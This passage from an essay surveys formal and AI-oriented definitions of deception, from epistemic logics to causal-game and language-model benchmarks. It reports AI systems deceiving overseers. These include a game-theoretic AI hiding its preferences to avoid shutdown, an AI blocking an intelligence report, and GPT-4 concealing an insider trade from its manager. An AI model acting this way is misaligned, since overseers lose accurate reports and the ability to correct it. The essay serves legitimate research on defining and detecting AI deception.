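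They introduce it for a case from Mahon. A crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells him there are no informants in the organization. The boss can't hope the agent will believe this, only that the agent will think the boss believes it.

If a deception formula uses this second kind of lie, with B_b B_a p as its consequence, the hearer always ends up with a false belief. The speaker believes ¬p, and beliefs are consistent, so the speaker does not believe p. The confused seller deceived the buyer about what the seller believed but not about the car, and a good set of definitions should be able to express both facts.

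### Lies as events

BIC cannot represent time, so it cannot describe a hearer changing their mind. Sakama used a logic that can describe this in "A Formal Account of Deception", published in *Deceptive and Counter-Deceptive Machines*, the proceedings of a 2015 AAAI symposium. The paper builds on a logic by Hans van Ditmarsch, who modelled how lies and bluffs between agents change their beliefs in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011).

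Van Ditmarsch treats an announcement as an event with a precondition. A truthful announcement, !_a p, requires that agent a believe p. A lying announcement, ¡_a p, requires that a believe ¬p, and a bluff requires that a believe neither p nor ¬p. The formula [¡_a p] q is true if q is true after a lies that p, or if a cannot lie that p because a does not believe ¬p.

The central idea is that a credulous hearer processes a lie as if it were a truthful announcement. Fowler, Thieme and Licato, in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, explain the axiom that expresses this:

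[¡_a p] B_b q ≡ (B_a ¬p ⊃ B_b [!_a p] q)

If a really is lying, then b believes q afterwards exactly when b already believed that q would be true after a *truthful* announcement of p. Announcements don't change facts about gearboxes. So if p and q are plain facts, "q is true after a truthfully announces p" amounts to "if a believes p, then q". With p in place of q, the axiom becomes:

[¡_a p] B_b p ≡ (B_a ¬p ⊃ B_b (B_a p ⊃ p))

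A lie about the gearbox therefore convinces a credulous buyer only if the buyer already thinks the seller would be right about it. A buyer who thinks the seller knows nothing about cars will conclude only that the seller believes the gearbox is sound. BIC could not derive this, because it has no rule for how hearers respond.

Under the same formula, a credulous buyer who is certain that the seller does not believe p would believe everything after the lie, contradictions included. This buyer accepts "if the seller believes p, then q" for every q, because the buyer takes the "if" part to be false. Van Ditmarsch therefore adapted the logic so that hearers do not accept lies they find unbelievable. Sakama's account also has sceptical agents, who add only beliefs consistent with those they already hold. Fowler and colleagues concentrate on sceptical agents and doubt that deceiving credulous ones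 is worth investigating, because a credulous agent must adopt whatever anyone tells it.

On their description, Sakama's deception by lying requires the hearer to come to believe a *false* sentence, which need not be the sentence the liar asserted. A reconstruction in the notation above would be:

¬q ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ [¡_a p] B_b q

The condition ¬q requires the buyer's belief to be false, so a seller who accidentally tells the truth about the gearbox has not deceived the buyer about it.

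However, the reconstructed formula again allows cases where the lie made no difference. If the brother has already convinced the buyer of q, the buyer still believes q after the seller's lie, so the formula holds. Adding the condition that b did not believe q beforehand would exclude this case, but it would also exclude a buyer who was about to give up a false belief until the seller's lie preserved it. Chisholm and Feehan count that buyer as deceived.

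### The causal account of 2021

Sakama returned to causation in two later papers. *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* (Sakama, 2017) presents a theory of causal relations between speech acts, beliefs and the truth of sentences. It calls a speech act trustful if the sentence is true and untrustful otherwise. It also calls the act truthful if the speaker believes the sentence and untruthful otherwise. The confused seller's statement is trustful but untruthful.

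Sakama's *Deception in Epistemic Causal Logic* (2021) distinguishes deception by lying, bluffing, truthful telling and omission. The first three differ in what the speaker believes about the sentence, and the paper adds omission to them. An announcement logic describes what happens after someone speaks, so it has no event for keeping quiet, whereas a causal rule can include the absence of an utterance among its conditions.

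This account very probably also makes falsity a formal condition of deception, which the 2014 paper's formulas did not. The paper defines deception as causing someone to have a false belief, but this is weak evidence because the 2014 paper used the same words. Stronger evidence is that the 2017 theory already distinguished the truth of a sentence from the speaker's belief in it, so the falsity condition was easy to state.

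Sakama no longer includes intention in the basic definitions, and treats intentional deception as a special case in which the speaker also means to deceive. Unlike an attempted deception, an intentional deception has to succeed. Dropping the intention requirement moves the account back towards Chisholm and Feehan, who thought that people can deceive by accident, and away from Carson.

The difference matters most for what Sakama calls indirect deception, where false information passes from person to person. Suppose a garage lies to the seller of a car about its gearbox, and the seller honestly repeats the claim to a buyer. The garage has deceived the buyer indirectly. The seller has also caused a false belief, but by saying something they believed. If intention is optional, that looks like deception by truthful telling. On Carson's view, the seller has deceived nobody, and most people would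 probably agree.

The 2021 logic also attaches a time to each belief, which helps it represent self-deception. In BIC, people can try to lie to themselves but can never succeed. If one assumes that nobody who believes something intends to stop believing it, they cannot even try. LIE_aa(p) requires agent a to believe ¬p, and its success requires a to believe p, which consistency forbids. The other three acts fail for similar reasons when directed at oneself.

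If beliefs are indexed by time, an agent a can believe ¬p at one moment and p at the next. For example, a man who knowingly writes a false, flattering account of a quarrel in his diary may believe it when he reads it years later. This is a kind of self-deception, but the philosopher Raphael Demos, whom Sakama and colleagues quote, had a harder case in mind, an inner conflict in which a person persuades himself of something he knows is false. The man with the diary has no such conflict if he has forgotten the truth by the time he believes what he wrote.

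## Later definitions of deception for AI agents

Sakama and Caminada could write down what each agent believes, because a belief in their logic is a formula. Programmers can do the same for an agent built around an explicit list of beliefs, but not for one that has learned its behaviour from data or from playing games, as language models have. Later authors therefore had to decide what should replace the belief operator B.

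### Programmed agents that model the hearer

In 2018, Ştefan Sarkadi, Alison Panisson and colleagues built a programmed agent that can lie, bullshit and deceive. They assumed that the agent was certain about its hearer's mind. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), they dropped that assumption and defined deception as an agent's intention to make another agent believe something the first agent believes is false, in pursuit of a further goal. The deceiver needs a theory of mind, a model of what the hearer believes and will infer.

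In their example, a buyer named Ivan asks a car dealer named Donald whether a BMW is safe. Donald believes it is not safe but wants Ivan to conclude that he should buy it.

1. Donald's model of Ivan contains the rule "if a car is safe, buy it".
2. Donald simulates both answers. "It is not safe" does not lead Ivan to the desired conclusion, and "it is safe" does.
3. Donald estimates the chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust in him, his own skill at judging that trust, and his confidence in his model of Ivan. Each is 0.8, so the result is about 0.51.
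4. A cautious deceiver needs at least 0.75, but a reckless one needs only 0.25. Donald is reckless and says that the car is safe.
5. Ivan is sceptical and believes only speakers he trusts at 0.75 or more. Donald passes, so Ivan believes him and concludes that he should buy the car.

The rule in Donald's model plays the same role as B_a B_b (p ⊃ q) in the half-truth formula of Sakama and colleagues. Here a program uses the rule to search for something to say, and the search could equally produce a true statement.

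The model gives a strange result when Ivan's trust is only 0.4. The estimate falls to 0.26, so a cautious Donald admits that the car is unsafe. Ivan assumes that Donald is lying, concludes that the car is safe, and decides to buy it. Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception", although it doesn't meet their own definition, which requires an intention. Under the 2010 formulas, it is not deception about the car's safety either, since Donald neither stated the falsehood nor kept quiet about the truth. That seems right, because he gave Ivan an honest warning.

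Sarkadi and colleagues assume that Ivan has not already reached the conclusion Donald wants, and that Donald always answers. Their model therefore covers only one of Chisholm and Feehan's eight forms of deception, the one in which the deceiver gives the victim a new false belief by commission.

### Reading belief and intention from behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues wanted a definition of deception for learning agents, and their first one did not refer to belief. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defined an *incentive* to deceive. In its main example, an AI knows whether it shares a human overseer's preferences, but the human does not. The AI chooses whether to help, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), the AI always helps and the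 human never shuts it down.

The AI's behaviour affects the human's decision only because the human cannot see the AI's type, and a human who could see it would decide differently. The AI therefore has an incentive to deceive.

This definition also covers keeping someone ignorant. In another example, an AI wants to prevent a nuclear launch and can block an intelligence report that it has not read. If the report probably indicates that no attack is coming, the human will not launch without reading it, so the AI blocks it. The 2010 formulas exclude this case because they require the deceiver to believe that p is false.

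Ward and colleagues considered this breadth useful for safety guarantees, but noted that many philosophers take deceit to be intentional. Later that year, Ward's *Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2022) adopted a narrower definition. A structural causal game is a graph of variables, decisions and payoffs for several agents, with rules for how each variable depends on others. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli set out the definition in a short conference paper, *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023), and a longer paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, followed at NeurIPS the same year.

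Their example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and its enemy doesn't know which. The army defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this before deciding whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In one equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only after a retreat. A weak army gets 2 points by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because the enemy would attack.

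Ward and colleagues first define belief. An agent believes p if it acts as though it knew p to be true, and would have acted differently had it known p to be false. In this equilibrium the enemy never attacks, just as if it knew the army was strong, but it would attack if it knew the army was weak. So the enemy believes the army is strong, and this belief is false when the army is weak.

An agent intends to influence an outcome if it acts for that reason. The test is whether the agent would have acted differently if the outcome were already settled. A weak army that defends would instead retreat and collect 3 points if the enemy were certain not to attack, so it defends in order to prevent the attack.

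With these two notions, S deceives T about p if:

- S intends to bring about T's decision,
- T believes p, and p is false, and
- S does not believe p.

The army defends whether or not it is strong, so its behaviour does not depend on p, and it does not believe p in the sense just defined. A weak army therefore deceives the enemy. The last condition excludes a tennis umpire who honestly makes a wrong call. The intention requirement excludes a submarine that reports a minefield's true position but misleads its listener because the channel is noisy.

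The war game also illustrates one of the forms of deception that Chisholm and Feehan list. An enemy with no information would hold back anyway, since nine in ten armies are strong. By defending, a weak army maintains the enemy's false belief that the army is strong, which a retreat would have corrected.

This account of belief has odd results. A strong army that can observe its own strength does not count as believing that it is strong, because it would have defended whether it was strong or weak. A buyer who will take the car whatever condition its gearbox is in has no belief about the gearbox, so no seller can deceive that buyer about it.

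### Measuring the effect on the hearer

Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues dropped intention and measured what happens to the listener. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, use the example of Sam, who is selling a house to Luca. Their measure is a kind of regret:

regret = Luca's expected reward without Sam's message − Luca's expected reward with it

Sam is deceptive if the regret is positive. (The printed equation reverses the two terms, but the text makes the meaning clear.) The reward can be the outcome of Luca's choices or the accuracy of Luca's beliefs. This definition takes into account that no speaker can mention everything and that a false statement sometimes brings a listener closer to the truth.

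Fifty people rated the deceptiveness of short exchanges. A measure combining both kinds of regret correlated with their ratings at 0.70 for house sales but only 0.37 for nutrition advice. The corresponding correlations for GPT-4's ratings were 0.19 and 0.16. The comparison probably overstates the combined measure's advantage, because the researchers fitted that measure by regression.

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) focused on the listener's beliefs. Their "belief misalignment" measure is how much further those beliefs are from the truth after the conversation than before it, divided by the number of utterances. In 60 dialogues, its correlation with human ratings was 0.788, higher than that of the four other measures they tried. They also report that eight language models behaved deceptively in about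 26% of turns without being told to deceive.

In the worn gearbox example, a buyer's belief can be expressed as the probability that the gearbox is sound. The score is 0.4 if a remark moves an undecided buyer from 0.5 to 0.9, and also 0.4 if it moves a buyer who was nearly sure of the wear from 0.1 to 0.5. Making someone lose a true belief therefore counts as much as giving them a false one. But if a buyer arrives at 0.9 and leaves at 0.9 because the seller never corrected the mistake, the score is zero, even though Chisholm and Feehan count this as deception by omission. The 2024 measure has the same gap because it also compares the listener's position with where they started.

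### Definitions for language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent definitions mostly agree that omissions can deceive. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, whatever the cause. It distinguishes fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", or misleading with true statements. It offers "fabrication" as a plainer word for the philosophers' "commission", but "fabrication" is narrower, since misleading with a true statement is also commission in Chisholm and Feehan's sense. All 50 benchmarks surveyed in the paper test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omission, which is harder to test because someone must first specify what the model should have said.

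*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for language models that use software tools, counts silence as concealment only if the model knew the omitted fact, the fact was material, and leaving it out would give the user a false understanding. The materiality condition limits how many agents count as deceivers, much as an obligation to warn would in the 2010 scheme. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) also requires evidence of an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression.

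Two other definitions require only an attempt to deceive, whether or not it succeeds. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information in order to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Trilemma* (2026) requires a systematic attempt to cause a false belief, whether by assertion, framing or omission, but "without reference to intent". It is hard to see how an attempt could lack intent. In practice, its automated judge checks for false or misleading statements.

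| Definition | Must it succeed? | Must the belief be false? | Is intention required? | Do omissions count? | Does causing ignorance count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sakama and Caminada, 2010 | Yes | Deceiver must think so | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Sarkadi and colleagues, 2019 | No | Deceiver must think so | Yes | Not modelled | No |
| Ward and colleagues, 2022 (incentive) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
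| Ward and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | No | No | If the listener ends up worse off than before | Loss of a true belief can |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Beliefs must move away from the truth | No | If beliefs get worse | Loss of a true belief does |
| *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, 2025 | No | Model must think so | Yes | Yes | No |
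| Shi and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Confidently Deceptive*, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | With evidence of an attempt | No |
| *AgentDecept*, 2026 | No | Yes | No | If known and material | No |
| *Trilemma*, 2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Ward and colleagues included ignorance in 2022 and left it out a year later, much as Sakama and Caminada did between 2010 and 2014.

### An undisclosed insider tip

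Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) re-examines a 2023 experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager. The model received an insider tip, traded on it, and then reported the trade to its own manager without disclosing the tip, although the prompt had not told it to lie.

The manager was fictional, so the report gave nobody a false belief. Under the definitions that require success, this was at most attempted deception. *AgentDecept*'s rule could still apply, because it depends on what impression the report *would* leave.

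Suppose that a real manager had read the report and already assumed that the firm's trades were lawful. If the model believed otherwise, the 2010 scheme would count this as deception by omission, because the model could have corrected the manager's false belief and did not. Abdulhai and colleagues' 2025 measure would be zero, because the manager's belief did not change. Their 2024 measure might even classify the model as altruistic if the report led the manager to a profitable decision. *Confidently Deceptive* would require evidence that the model was trying to preserve the false impression.

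Applying Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition requires knowing whether the model would have disclosed the tip if the manager's reaction had already been settled, which can't be determined from the transcript alone.

### Can language models believe and intend?

Taking what philosophers call the intentional stance means explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that this is often useful for language models, but argues that it can be much harder than for people or animals, because what a model seems to believe changes easily with the prompt, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Some philosophers hold that a real belief requires an internal structure that represents what the agent believes.

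Later definitions of deception for AI agents are usually based on what a system does, not on its mental states. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* defines deception only by whether a system's signals lead a receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. Shi and colleagues likewise call their aim "operational, not philosophical".

Shkolnikov objects using the example of a machine that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether it trades on insider information, and the other determines whether it reports doing so truthfully. In a quarter of its runs, the machine trades and hides the trade. These runs look like deceit, although nothing in the machine selects the false report for its effect on anyone.

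Sarkadi's short 2018 paper *Deception* had made a similar point about people. Someone who hates tea can pretend to like it by drinking it every day in front of a friend, who sees only the behaviour and will draw the wrong conclusion.

These examples are a problem for definitions based only on outputs, but much less of a problem for Ward and colleagues' definition, which depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If the recipient's reaction were already settled, the coins would fall as before, so the machine has no intention to influence anyone. The tea drinker would switch to coffee if the friend's opinion were already settled, so the tea drinker does intend to influence the friend.

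Shkolnikov proposes a comparable test, which compares two false statements. Denying a trade that took place protects the model's gains, but admitting to one that never happened gains it nothing. A model that favours only the false denial is responding to the advantage of misleading someone. The test uses the scores the model gives to possible next words, because choosing among those words at random can produce a lie that the model scored below the truth.

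He also argues that a goal supplied by a prompt is not the model's own, just as a person who reads out a misleading script did not devise the deception. This distinction matters more for deciding whom to blame and how to prevent a repeat than for deciding whether deception took place, and his own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside.

The functional reply is therefore good enough for a definition, but it is hard to apply. Researchers can rerun a language model under changed conditions as often as they like, which they cannot do with a person. But if changing the prompt also changes what the model believes or the role it is playing, the two runs differ in more than the recipient's reaction. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

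### The influence of the 2010 paper

In 2018, Sarkadi credited the 2010 paper with formalizing several types of deception. The 2019 paper by Sarkadi and colleagues cites it twice, once for the differences between forms of dishonesty and once among earlier logical work. The mechanism for their agents comes from two theories of how people communicate, Information Manipulation Theory 2 and Interpersonal Deception Theory, and the agents do not use the 2010 paper's eight formulas.

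In their 2023 conference paper, Ward and colleagues cited Sakama's later causal account but not the 2010 paper. They grouped that account with other symbolic approaches that they considered insufficient for learning agents, and took their own definition from Carson. In 2024, Abdulhai and colleagues cited nothing by Sakama. In 2025, they listed "A Formal Account of Dishonesty" among many works on defining deception, and summarized Chisholm and Feehan directly.

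Shi and colleagues' work most closely resembles the 2010 paper in separating what a deceiver says from what it leaves out. They credit that distinction to Chisholm and Feehan and to Carson, so a common source explains the resemblance better than Sakama and Caminada's influence does.
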